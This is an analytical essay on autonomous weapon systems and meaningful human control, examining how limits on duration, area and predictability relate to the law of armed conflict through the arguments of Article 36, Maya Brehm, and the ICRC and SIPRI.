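# Limits on time, area and predictability as a condition of meaningful human control over weapons

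## The gap between a human decision and the use of force

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Landmines and naval mines fit this description, as do some missile-defence systems and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect something to attack. Because a sensor reading triggers the strike, the strike may come minutes or hours after the person decides to use the weapon, and kilometres from any place they had in mind. Lawyers, philosophers, soldiers and campaigners disagree about how large this gap in time and distance can be before the person is no longer deciding what the weapon hits. One common proposal is to limit how long the weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover and how unpredictable its behaviour and surroundings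 may be. Article 36, a British non-profit group named after a treaty provision on the review of new weapons, connects such limits with "meaningful human control", its term for the human involvement required in each individual attack.

### How the weapon finds its target

In a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes describes a process that all these weapons share. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and if the data meet certain conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place. No person looks at the data between the sensing and the use of force. The conditions that trigger force make up the weapon's target profile.

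The apparatus can be very simple. In a common type of anti-personnel mine it is a spring, which compresses and sets off the charge when something heavier than about 10 kg bears down on it. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way with a threshold of around 150 kg. Other weapons already in service have profiles built on the heat and shape of a tank, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and under the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) a crude device counts as much as a complex one. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose mandate includes promoting the laws of war.)

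A target profile is a stand-in for the target. The soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine wants to hit enemy troops, but the profile covers everything above 10 kg, including farmers, children and goats. Moyes concludes that a user needs to know everything that falls within the profile, including what the user does not want to hit. If a weapon strikes anything with the heat of a vehicle engine and the user wants to hit armoured vehicles, a road with civilian traffic is a very bad place to use it.

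Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes two more sophisticated weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition for attacking air-defence radars, into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy orbits and searches for radar emissions, compares any it detects with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. It aborts if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael, has a mode in which software learns the features of a target type before the strike and then compares them with the view from the bomb's seeker. With both weapons, people decide beforehand which kinds of object are lawful targets, and the weapon selects the particular object.

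Most guns, shells and bombs apply force to a "where and when", in Moyes's terms, rather than to a "what". An artillery officer who fires a shell has judged that the target is at a certain place at that time, though the intelligence may be wrong or the shell may go astray. A guided missile can also depend on a human judgment about the target. If an operator picks out one tank and the missile then steers itself onto it, the ICRC does not count the missile as an autonomous weapon system, however sophisticated the steering, because a person chose the target. Governments still disagree about exactly which weapons count as autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript of one negotiating session, a delegate mentioned other states' worry that the definition could be too narrow if it excluded "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from the crew after launch.

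### What the commander does not know

An operator who has picked out one tank can look at it before firing, and may see a farmhouse beside it or the crew climbing out with their hands up. A commander who launches a Harpy knows only a category of target, an area and a period of time. (Here and throughout, a commander is the person who decides to use the weapon and answers for the attack, whatever their rank.) *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, calls this the core problem: the surroundings trigger the weapon, so the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, the timing or the location of the strike.

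When deciding to use force, a commander relies on an assessment of who and what is in the area and what the weapon will do there. This is true of every weapon, since even a shell takes time to land, but the gap between the decision and the use of force can be far larger for some weapons than for others.

Armed forces have mostly kept the gap between a human decision and the use of force small so far. By the ICRC's account, they typically use autonomous weapon systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the systems are fixed in place, and in almost all cases a human operator watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they have done to civilians led states to restrict them and then to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty. The ICRC is concerned that loitering munitions,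 swarms and the use of artificial intelligence in targeting are now weakening the practices that have limited the other systems.

### One field, two versions

In a simple case, a commander judges at 10:00 that a 1 km² field holds enemy armoured vehicles and no civilians, and sends a weapon that may strike any armoured vehicle there until 10:30. In a second case, the commander, the weapon and the target profile are the same, but the area is 25 km² and the weapon stays active for six hours, until 16:00.

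The time allowed is the duration, or how long a weapon may strike without a new human decision, and the area is its geographical scope. Another variable is scale, the number of strikes the weapon may make before that decision, which the commander has not limited in either version. Multiplying area by time gives a crude measure of how much the 10:00 assessment has to cover. The result is half a square-kilometre-hour in the half-hour version and 150 in the six-hour version, 300 times as much.

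This case is favourable for the weapon. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers are military objects by their nature, so a tank will still be one at 15:00. A lorry that the army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a much harder case, since it becomes a civilian object again when the soldiers get off and the army hands it back. In the field, it is mainly the situation around the tanks that can change. A family may drive in along a track, or a crew may surrender.

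There are therefore two kinds of predictability. The predictability of the weapon is how well its users can foresee what it will do in given conditions. The predictability of the environment is how well they can foresee the conditions the weapon will meet while it is active. An engineer can improve the first by testing the weapon, but testing does not affect whether the family is on the track.

### The rules on attacks

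The applicable law is international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. The most relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Most of them regulate "attacks", which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence".

That definition was easier to apply when a weapon struck soon after someone fired it. Suppose that in the half-hour version the weapon strikes three tanks, at 10:05, 10:12 and 10:28. Lawyers disagree about whether that is one attack or three, and about when it began. The ICRC counts each instance of selecting and striking a target as a separate attack, but dates the start of all of them to activation, at 10:00. It reasons that the law requires humans to make the legal assessments, and that with this kind of weapon they can make them only before activation. Boulanin and colleagues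 also date the start to activation, arguing that anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, even if no sensor has detected it yet. On a rival interpretation, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target, so the third attack would begin shortly before 10:28, when no human was making a decision.

Counting an attack from the weapon's activation keeps a person at the beginning of every attack, but it can also make an attack very long. In the six-hour version, an attack could begin at 10:00 and the only strike could come at 15:55.

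Three rules govern what the commander may do.

**Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The status of a person or a building can therefore change between a weapon's activation and its strike, in a person's case within seconds. The rule also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective.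 The ICRC gives the example of sending a weapon to attack military troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack, even on a proper military objective, if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must judge this in advance, weighing two things that nobody can measure on one scale. In the half-hour version, the commander has good reason to think the field is empty of civilians, so there is little expected harm to weigh. In the six-hour version, the commander must estimate who might be near an unknown vehicle, at an unknown spot, at any time before 16:00. The military advantage can also change, since a tank that blocks an advance at 10:10 may matter little by mid-afternoon.

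Under the rules on precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be disproportionate. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be disproportionate. Lawyers dispute what this last duty requires of a commander who has launched a weapon and cannot see what it is about to hit.

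The gap causes the most direct legal trouble for the duty to verify targets. Sari, in his article for the Lieber Institute, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the prospective target, judging how reliable the information is, deciding what the target is in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one so classified. People can finish all four before launch if a person has preselected the target, but not if the weapon selects it. As Sari points out, a commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

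The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but it reserves the judgement of lawfulness to humans. It therefore asks commanders to assess at activation every strike that could occur, over the whole area and period, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari objects that there is nothing specific to verify yet at activation. He adds that a rule reserving every legal determination to humans would, if applied strictly, make all autonomous weapon systems unlawful, a conclusion that the ICRC does not draw. His objection is serious, but both sides accept that nobody can confirm at 10:00 that whatever sets off the weapon at 10:20 will be one of the vehicles the commander had in mind. They disagree about what follows from this.

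### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The talks began in 2014 as informal meetings. In 2017 they moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts reports and recommendations for the treaty's parties (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

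The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, lists limits on duration, geographical scope and number of engagements among the ways for users to control a weapon's effects. It groups these with the types of target under "scale", a wider use of the word than the one above. Under the draft, a weapon does not fall outside the definition of these systems merely because a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The weapon in the example therefore remains autonomous even when given an instruction such as "armoured vehicles in this field".

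None of this is binding. In November 2026, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel, among others, opposed them (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, 2026). The conference agreed to work out new rules within two years but did not decide whether they would be binding. Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate".

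### The question and four answers

In the example, a strike at 10:01 on a tank that was in the field at 10:00 is about as close to an ordinary shot as this kind of weapon allows. A strike at 15:50, four kilometres away, on a vehicle that arrived in the afternoon is harder to describe as the commander's decision. When a strike stops being the commander's decision is partly a legal question, because someone must have applied the rules to that strike, and partly a moral one, because people may doubt that the strike was the commander's own act.

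Article 36 argues that the law requires a human judgement about each individual attack, so an operation that lasts too long or covers too wide an area is no longer an attack the commander has judged. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues argue that the decision covers the effects the commander can foresee, given the limits on the weapon and its surroundings. On another view, a decision that was reasonable at 10:00 remains valid for the strikes it authorised, even if the field has changed by the time they land. Others hold that the commander can set the conditions for a strike in advance, and that the decision then covers any strike that meets them, whether at 10:20 or at 15:50.

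## Article 36's argument that an attack must be bounded in time and space

Article 36 developed its argument between 2013 and 2021, mostly in short papers for diplomats. The argument began as a dispute with the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised Parliament that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less categorical in a 2011 doctrine note, which described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the control system properly assessed principles such as distinction and proportionality.

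Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013). It welcomed the minister's promise but pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so "human control" on its own rules out very little. It asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase it had coined, and gave three minimum requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object is a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who plan and carry it out must be accountable for the outcome.

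The word "individual" matters as much here as "meaningful". Article 36 accepted that one attack may strike several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. The ministry's imagined aircraft could therefore fail the test even if it never hit a wrong target.

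Others soon took up the phrase. Lord Astor called meaningful human control an emergent concept in a parliamentary answer, which Article 36 reproduced in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. He said that in British operations a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* likewise called for humans to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Neither statement settled how long an individual attack may last or how much ground it may cover.

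### The argument step by step

Article 36 took up that question at the Geneva talks on 15 April 2015, telling delegates that "an attack must be bounded in time and space". Richard Moyes gave the reasoning a year later in a background paper, Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control*. He developed it further with Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations, in a briefing paper of the same month, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Put together, the argument runs like this:

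1. Humans, and not machines, apply the law of armed conflict, and they must apply it to each attack separately.
2. To apply the law to an attack, they need to know the particular circumstances of that attack.
3. The wider the area in which a weapon may strike, and the longer it may go on striking, the less they can know about those circumstances.
4. An attack without limits in time and area would therefore give humans nothing specific to judge, and the legal rules would lose their content.

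Writing for Article 36, Moyes argues that a weapon only runs a process, while the commander applies the law by foreseeing what that process will do and judging whether the attack is lawful. An engineer can program a weapon to strike heat patterns typical of armoured fighting vehicles, and the results may be exactly what the law calls for. Moyes would still want a human to judge each attack, even if the weapon's sensor never confused a lorry with a tank.

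Article 36 had given a reason for this in 2013. The proportionality rule sets no fixed point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and lawyers and governments then argue over whether it was a good one. The law develops through those arguments. The group thought that if machines took over the judgement, the nature of the law would change, and that better software testing would not address this concern.

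Moyes argues from several provisions of Additional Protocol I, read together, that the judgement must be made for each attack. The rules on precautions address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who can only be people, and the rule of distinction ties each attack to a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. He infers that a human must make a legal determination about that objective in those circumstances. The inference is reasonable, but no provision specifies how often a human must decide, and Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Moyes does not claim that current law confines these weapons very narrowly.

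He gives two reasons why knowledge weakens with time. People and objects may enter or leave the area unpredictably. The commander's purpose may also change after launch, so that the commander no longer wants to strike a lawful target. This can happen even where nothing has moved, for instance if a ceasefire is about to begin or friendly troops now need the bridge that the enemy tanks are standing on. Area matters because a commander tends to know less about each part of a large area than about a small one.

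Moyes adds that the comparison holds only for environments of equal complexity, since a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. Article 36 had allowed for this in its 2015 remarks, which listed four things that reduce a user's control over a weapon's effects: a longer period of operation, a wider area, broader "proxy indicators" (the group's earlier term for the target profile), and a setting that contains many people and objects matching that profile. Some governments call such a setting a cluttered environment. The group concluded that an attack must be contained enough for a commander to gather and weigh the facts needed to judge its military usefulness, necessity, risk to civilians, legality and moral acceptability.

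### The envelope around the sensor

In his 2019 discussion paper on target profiles, Moyes places the whole process, from sensing to the use of force, inside an "envelope" of time and space that the commander sets.

Article 36 measures the envelope by the area and period in which a weapon's sensors can trigger force, not by how far the weapon can travel or how long it can stay in the air. A drone might fly for five hours and cover 200 km, but if its crew has set it to search and strike only over one valley during the last ten minutes, the envelope is that valley and those ten minutes. Crews and designers can shrink the envelope by fitting a timer that destroys or deactivates the weapon, fixing the weapon in one place, or keeping a link through which an operator can stop it or give it a new task.

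Some guided missiles also have an envelope, because the operator picks out a target but does not fix the exact place and moment of impact. The envelope matters much more with an autonomous weapon system, because nobody has chosen the specific target inside it.

In a podcast from Article 36 (2021), Moyes and his colleague Elizabeth Minor apply the idea to weapons that armed forces already have. Some artillery shells release munitions that use sensors to search for armoured vehicles for perhaps a few seconds over a fairly small area, so the commander can judge what they are likely to encounter. The crew of a missile-defence system can point it at one part of the sky, watch for civilian aircraft and switch it off, although Moyes acknowledges that such systems have shot down airliners. Landmines, by contrast, have no end date and have gone on killing people long after peace agreements. Their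 location was at least supposed to be controlled, because a mine stays where a soldier puts it, but armies lost track of where they had laid mines, and floods washed some away.

The artillery example is the strongest support for the argument. Suppose an engineer kept the same sensor, software and target profile but let the munition search a far wider area for hours. More things could trigger it by mistake, and a real tank might be standing next to civilians whose presence nobody could have foreseen. Moyes says that the same sensing function might then become uncontrollable. Only the search area and duration would have changed, so a rule based solely on how advanced the technology is would miss the problem. For this reason, the group wants the law to cover simple sensor-triggered weapons as well as complex future ones.

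The number and force of the strikes also matter. If a weapon might mistake its target, each further strike is another chance for it to do so. A large warhead adds to the problem, because the commander needs to know what is around the point of impact but does not know where that point will be.

### Which parts of control depend on time and area

Moyes proposed in 2016 that control over a weapon has four elements. Time and area affect them to very different degrees.

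| Element of control | What it requires | How it depends on time and area |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The weapon responds as expected and fails safely, and its users understand how it works | Only slightly. Engineers build these qualities in, though a flaw has more chances to do harm in a larger envelope |
| Accurate information | The user knows what the attack is for, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will meet | Heavily where the surroundings are concerned, very little where the weapon is |
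| Timely judgement and intervention | A human starts the weapon while the information is still relevant, and can step in later if necessary | Directly on time, and on area because a wider area is harder to watch |
| Accountability | The commander answers for the attack, and others answer for the technology and the information | Indirectly. It is harder to blame a commander for what nobody could have foreseen |

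Limits on time and area therefore mostly help keep the commander's knowledge of the surroundings accurate. They do little to give users control over a weapon whose behaviour they cannot understand. Article 36 would prohibit such weapons, along with any that target people.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) turned these elements into questions for the officials who review new weapons before their armed forces adopt them. Can a commander restrict the area enough to evaluate the strikes that may occur in it? Could circumstances change while the weapon is operating so that a strike becomes ineffective, undesirable or illegal? What can the weapon report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its settings? The elements also affect one another. The group noted that a weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow profile.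 A munition that strikes anything with a hot engine should be confined to a smaller area and a shorter period than one that responds only to the acoustic signature of a particular warship.

Roff and Moyes set no standard length for "timely" either, saying it might mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology, the context and the harm a mistake could do. They insist only that a human start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant. If a commander launches at 10:00 using a photograph taken the previous evening, much of the period in which the photograph is useful has already passed, even if the weapon strikes at 10:01.

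### How one attack could grow into a campaign

Suppose a general orders an autonomous swarm to destroy the enemy's armour across a province within a month. If that whole operation counts as one attack, a single human judgement at the start meets the requirement of one judgement per attack, even if hundreds of strikes follow and nobody has considered any of them.

Military planners distinguish the tactical level, where units fight particular engagements, from the operational level above it and the strategic level at the top. Moyes, writing for Article 36, is most concerned that autonomous weapons will shift the idea of an attack above the tactical level, because they make it practical to strike over areas and periods that no one would previously have treated as one engagement. If commanders made legal judgements only at the strategic level, he argues, they could approve a large operation for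 its broad expected results even though it contained many individual actions that were violations in themselves. Commanders can identify specific risks to civilians more accurately when they assess specific events over a shorter time and a narrower area.

Roff and Moyes point out that the law does not define an individual attack in practical terms, and that new technology can shift the accepted meaning of the word without any government amending a treaty. They therefore think it is not enough to say that autonomous weapons must comply with the law. They argue that humans must exercise control at the lowest level at which they must apply the law, so an order from a strategic commander does not count as control over the engagements below. They also argue that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and judges the new attack. In 2019 Moyes added that commanders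 should not merge several distinct military objectives into one.

He makes the same complaint about governments that regard national weapon reviews as a sufficient safeguard. Reviewers check a new weapon against existing law, but if the weapon's use has loosened the meaning of "attack", the weapon has helped to weaken the standard they apply. The 2017 paper therefore proposes a new international obligation to ensure human control, with national reviews as one way of carrying it out.

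Moyes's 2016 warning was a forecast, since he cited no government that had described a long autonomous operation as a single attack. It has some basis in existing legal opinion, however. In *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 study for the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, Maya Brehm reports that most commentators think one attack can include a series of engagements. Britain and several other states made a reservation to that effect when they ratified Additional Protocol I. Brehm also finds that some legal writers tend to move the legal assessment back to the decision to deploy the weapon.

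### Brehm's legal case for limits

Brehm strengthens the argument's legal basis by asking when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The drafters of the Protocol reportedly believed that an attack occurs whenever a mine directly endangers a person, but they did not say when that danger starts.

If an attack starts when the weapon detects or selects somebody, a human has to control every detection or selection, which leaves little or no room for autonomous weapons. Brehm thinks this strictness may well be justified, since a mobile weapon with many sensors could endanger far more people than a mine. If the attack starts when the weapon is activated, there is room for autonomous weapons, but the commander may launch the attack without knowing how many strikes it will involve or what will be around them. Brehm concludes that the targeting rules can protect people only if commanders set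 suitable limits in space and time.

Limits are important even to people who disagree with Article 36 about what an attack is. Anyone who thinks an attack begins when the weapon is activated still needs some way to stop a decision made at 10:00 from covering whatever the weapon may do next week.

Brehm thinks that if a weapon searches for enemy tanks within a restricted sensor range and for a limited period, the commander can arguably presume that any tank it finds will be a military objective. The presumption weakens as the area, the period or the target profile expands. In the 1970s states rejected proposals to list categories of lawful targets and chose a definition that requires someone to look at the context. Even a sensor that recognised tanks perfectly would therefore establish only that an object is a tank, not that it is a lawful target.

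Her account also covers changes in the applicable law, which Moyes does not discuss. During an armed conflict, force used against people may fall under the permissive rules for combat or the much stricter rules for policing. On one view, this depends partly on how far a party controls the situation, for example whether its troops could arrest a person instead of attacking. If they gain that control at noon, a weapon launched that morning may keep operating under the combat rules when the stricter ones now apply. Humans therefore need to notice the change and adapt the operation.

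In addition to limits, Brehm wants "active and constant" control over each attack, by which she means continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. She draws on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, who combines limits on time and area with regular reassessment of what the weapon is doing. She also draws on Lieblich and Benvenisti, who argue that humans must keep the ability to adjust because nobody can settle in advance what will be reasonable in a given situation. On this view, a cruise missile can still be lawful as long as the user controls and sufficiently limits the space and time in which it functions independently.

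Brehm is more an ally of Article 36 than an outside check on it. Moyes commented on a draft of her study, the group's 2017 paper cites her on stretching the meaning of "attack", and she later wrote a policy note for the group, *Targeting people* (2019). Her legal reasoning therefore has to be judged on its merits, and the part about activation is quite strong.

### Are the limits necessary, and are they enough?

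Simple arithmetic helps to test the claim that knowledge weakens as time and area grow. If events that the commander did not foresee and that would make a strike unlawful, such as a family driving up to a tank, occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−rAT). Here r is the number of events per square kilometre per hour, A is the area and T is the time. The rates below are invented, and real events come in clusters, but the comparison is still useful.

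If events occur at a rate of one per hour in every 100 km², the chance of at least one event is about 0.5% in the half-hour version of the example, with its 1 km² field, and about 78% in the six-hour version, with 25 km². For any fixed rate, the risk increases with area and duration, and in this sense Moyes is right that his conclusion follows logically.

On an open sea where such events are 100 times rarer, the large envelope carries a risk of only about 1.5%. Near a busy road with two events per square kilometre per hour, the small envelope carries a risk of about 63%. Whether a limit is acceptable therefore depends on where the weapon is used as well as on the size of the envelope.

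Limits on time and area are not sufficient. In his 2019 paper for Article 36, Moyes writes that such constraints do not in themselves ensure adequate information, so people still have to gather it. For example, ordering a weapon to stop after ten minutes does not give a commander any information about the field where it will operate.

The argument shows that some limit is necessary, because nobody can judge the circumstances of an attack that might happen anywhere at any time. It does not show that the limit must be tight, or that time and area are what matter. In the 2021 podcast, Moyes calls both a "proxy" for how well the user understands the surroundings. If so, a commander who can understand them by other means could justify looser limits. Moyes mentions one such means, which is fencing and guarding an area so that civilians stay out, as the CCW's rules on certain landmines require.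 But he worries that this shifts the burden onto civilians to keep away, and that guards may have to flee while the mines remain. Minor is suspicious of a related argument, that loose limits are harmless at sea or in deserts. She says that these places are not empty and that governments use them as theoretical examples to win acceptance for weapons they may use elsewhere.

The claim about knowledge also faces a serious objection, because some things become easier to predict on a larger scale. An insurer can predict quite well how many houses in a large city will burn down this year, but not which ones. Similarly, an army with good test data might forecast the share of mistaken strikes over a month better than the result of a single half-hour. If the legal test were based on totals, a bigger operation could be more predictable than a smaller one.

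Article 36 can answer that the law applies to each attack. A low rate of mistakes over a month does not show that the vehicle in front of the sensor now is a military objective. I find this answer convincing as a reading of the duty to verify targets, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the claim that the law applies separately to small, individual attacks. According to Brehm, people who defend autonomous weapons often ask whether these weapons would cause fewer wrongful casualties overall than weapons under human control. Someone who thinks that is the right question can accept everything Moyes says about uncertainty and still reject his conclusion.

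### Why there are no numbers

In eight years of papers, Article 36 never proposed a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. The group gives good practical reasons for this. Environments and weapons differ, and the appropriate time and area depend on the target profile and on each other. Moyes says in the podcast that no single limit would suit every case. He wrote in 2019 that any fixed figure for the number of strikes would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary. Roff and Moyes add that where to draw the line is a political choice that governments will make differently.

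Article 36 suggests general obligations for users. They would have to control the area and duration of an attack so that a commander can fulfil the legal duties that apply to it. The strikes would have to follow the human judgement soon enough for that judgement to be relevant to the circumstances.

This argument does not help a commander much in deciding whether six hours is too long. Six hours is too long if it prevents the judgement that the law requires, but the law does not specify how much a commander must know to make that judgement. Moyes concedes the point with an example. It might be reasonable to let a weapon strike the individual vehicles in a group if the group is in a reasonably bounded area that the commander knows about. But he says that the law alone does not settle when a legal assessment becomes unreasonable as the vehicles spread over a wider area that the commander understands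 less well.

The absence of numbers does not refute the argument. The proportionality rule has no numbers either, and commanders apply it. Cases can be clear on both sides of a line even if nobody can place it exactly. But the lack of numbers is a particular weakness here, because Article 36 starts from the fear that governments will stretch a vague word. A government willing to call a month of strikes one "attack" will probably also be willing to call its commander's information "sufficient". Critics argue that any version strict enough to prevent this would condemn weapons already in accepted use.

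The group replies that it always offered meaningful human control as a way to organise the debate, not to settle it. Moyes wants governments to say openly whether they accept limits on area, duration and the number of strikes. He hopes that a shared obligation will lead them to use weapons for shorter times and over smaller areas. That is plausible, but it depends on governments wanting tighter limits.

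### The verdict on the two fields

The half-hour version of the example would probably satisfy Article 36. The commander has recently assessed the 1 km² area, the armoured vehicles are grouped in a bounded area, and tanks are among the few objects whose military status is fairly stable. The crews inside do not change this, because Article 36 would ban target profiles that represent people but treats harm to people when a weapon strikes an object as a separate matter. However, half an hour is much longer than the few seconds for which sensor-fused artillery searches, so Article 36 could not simply treat it as established practice.

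The commander has not limited the number of strikes, which the user would have to set or control under the obligations suggested in 2019. If the commander saw four tanks at 10:00 and the weapon can strike twelve times, the fifth strike would hit something nobody had assessed. The commander would also need to know what else in the field could match the target profile.

The six-hour version fails as it stands, because a column that drives into the 25 km² area at 15:00 was not part of any objective the commander judged at 10:00. Striking it looks like a new attack that the weapon has begun without a new human decision. The commander could fix this by dividing the operation into stages, checking part of the area again and making a new decision at each one. Brehm would accept such periodic control if it were frequent enough. An operator who watched the whole area and could stop the weapon would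 also help, but only if the operator knew enough about each approaching target to make a real judgement.

Article 36's argument does not settle whether a commander has enough control over a weapon that may strike anywhere in 5 km² for two hours. Multiplying area by time gives ten square-kilometre-hours, which is 20 times the small envelope and a fifteenth of the large one. Article 36 can therefore say that the commander has less control than with the small envelope and more than with the large one. Whether that is enough depends on what the commander knows about those 5 km² and on how much knowledge is sufficient, a standard the group leaves for governments to set.

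## The Red Cross and SIPRI account: limits that let the commander foresee the effects

At a two-day workshop held by SIPRI and the ICRC in Stockholm in June 2019, experts worked through realistic hypothetical missions for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The missions differed in target profile, sensors, warhead and the likelihood of meeting civilians, and no single set of limits suited all of them. In the resulting study a year later, Boulanin and colleagues therefore set a standard for what a commander must know and let the mix of limits depend on the mission.

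Under that standard, the commander must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the particular place where it will operate, and must exercise judgement and intent in using force there. Limits on time and area matter because they are one way to meet the standard, which does not itself mention them.

A commander who activates a weapon against armoured vehicles in a field assumes that the vehicles are there, that no civilians will arrive, and that nothing else in the field will set the weapon off. Boulanin and colleagues regard it as fundamental to the lawfulness of the attack that such assumptions remain valid. Their study describes three kinds of control. The commander can restrict the weapon or control its surroundings to keep the assumptions valid, and can have someone watch for the moment they fail.

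### Controls on the weapon

The most important restriction is on the type of target. If a weapon strikes only warships or incoming missiles, the commander may reasonably assume that whatever matches the profile will be a military objective, as long as the target's nature will not change while the weapon is active. A narrow profile also helps, such as one that requires a certain speed and radar signature as well as heat. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, though it will not include a field hospital that medics set up after the list was made. These restrictions reduce uncertainty about what the weapon will hit, but not about where the target will be or who will be near it.

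Limits on duration and area reduce the number of things that can change, as Article 36 also argues. But a short time limit does not help with changes that take seconds, such as a crew climbing out with their hands up.

The commander also needs to know how many munitions the weapon can deliver and what each will do on impact. A cap of four strikes, for example, limits the possible harm but does not make the effects of each strike easier to foresee. Designers can back up these limits with a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or exceeds its permitted area or time.

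Boulanin and colleagues doubt that restrictions on the weapon are enough by themselves, given how quickly most battlefields change.

### Controls on the surroundings

A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships away by radio. On land, soldiers can put up fences and warning signs. If these measures work, they remove most of the uncertainty about bystanders and make an imprecise target profile less dangerous, because no civilian lorry is there to be mistaken for a military one.

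The measures do not protect enemy soldiers who are wounded or want to surrender, since nobody can fence them out of a battle. They also last only as long as someone can enforce them, and the enemy may interfere. Armies marked and fenced minefields for decades, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that this ultimately failed to protect civilians. In towns, it may be impossible to keep civilians out. The authors insist that even in an empty area, commanders must still make the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions that the law requires.

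### Control by a human supervisor

A supervisor watches the weapon and its surroundings and can veto a strike or switch the weapon off. Of the three controls, only supervision can deal with a change nobody expected.

The weakness of human supervision is that people pay less attention to a machine the more reliable they think it is, and they override or ignore one that has given false alarms. They also struggle to take over in an emergency. American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. Boulanin and colleagues report that the commander in charge asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

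Supervision also takes a lot of people. The study cites a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who research how people work with robots. The number of humans needed is the number of vehicles, plus the number of payloads they carry, plus one safety officer. A single drone with one payload therefore needs three people, and a swarm of 20 such drones needs 41. That would cancel much of the reduction in personnel that makes swarms attractive. An enemy may also jam the link, and even when the link works, a command can take from milliseconds to minutes to be carried out.

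### Can one limit make up for another?

Several passages in the study suggest that commanders can make up for a weaker limit by tightening others. Where one kind of control is inadequate, others "may rise in prominence". A weapon that operates for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller area, fail-safes and more control over its surroundings. If the enemy may jam the link to the weapon, restrictions on targets matter more. In some narrow circumstances, a weapon used only against objects might not need a supervisor, if the other controls make the commander certain enough that it will not endanger protected people or objects.

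Boulanin and colleagues say that the permissible area and duration depend on the weapon and its location, among other things. One can fairly infer that a tighter area allows a longer time, but they never say so. They describe what must become stricter when something else becomes looser or fails, and they call for strict limits on duration in any case.

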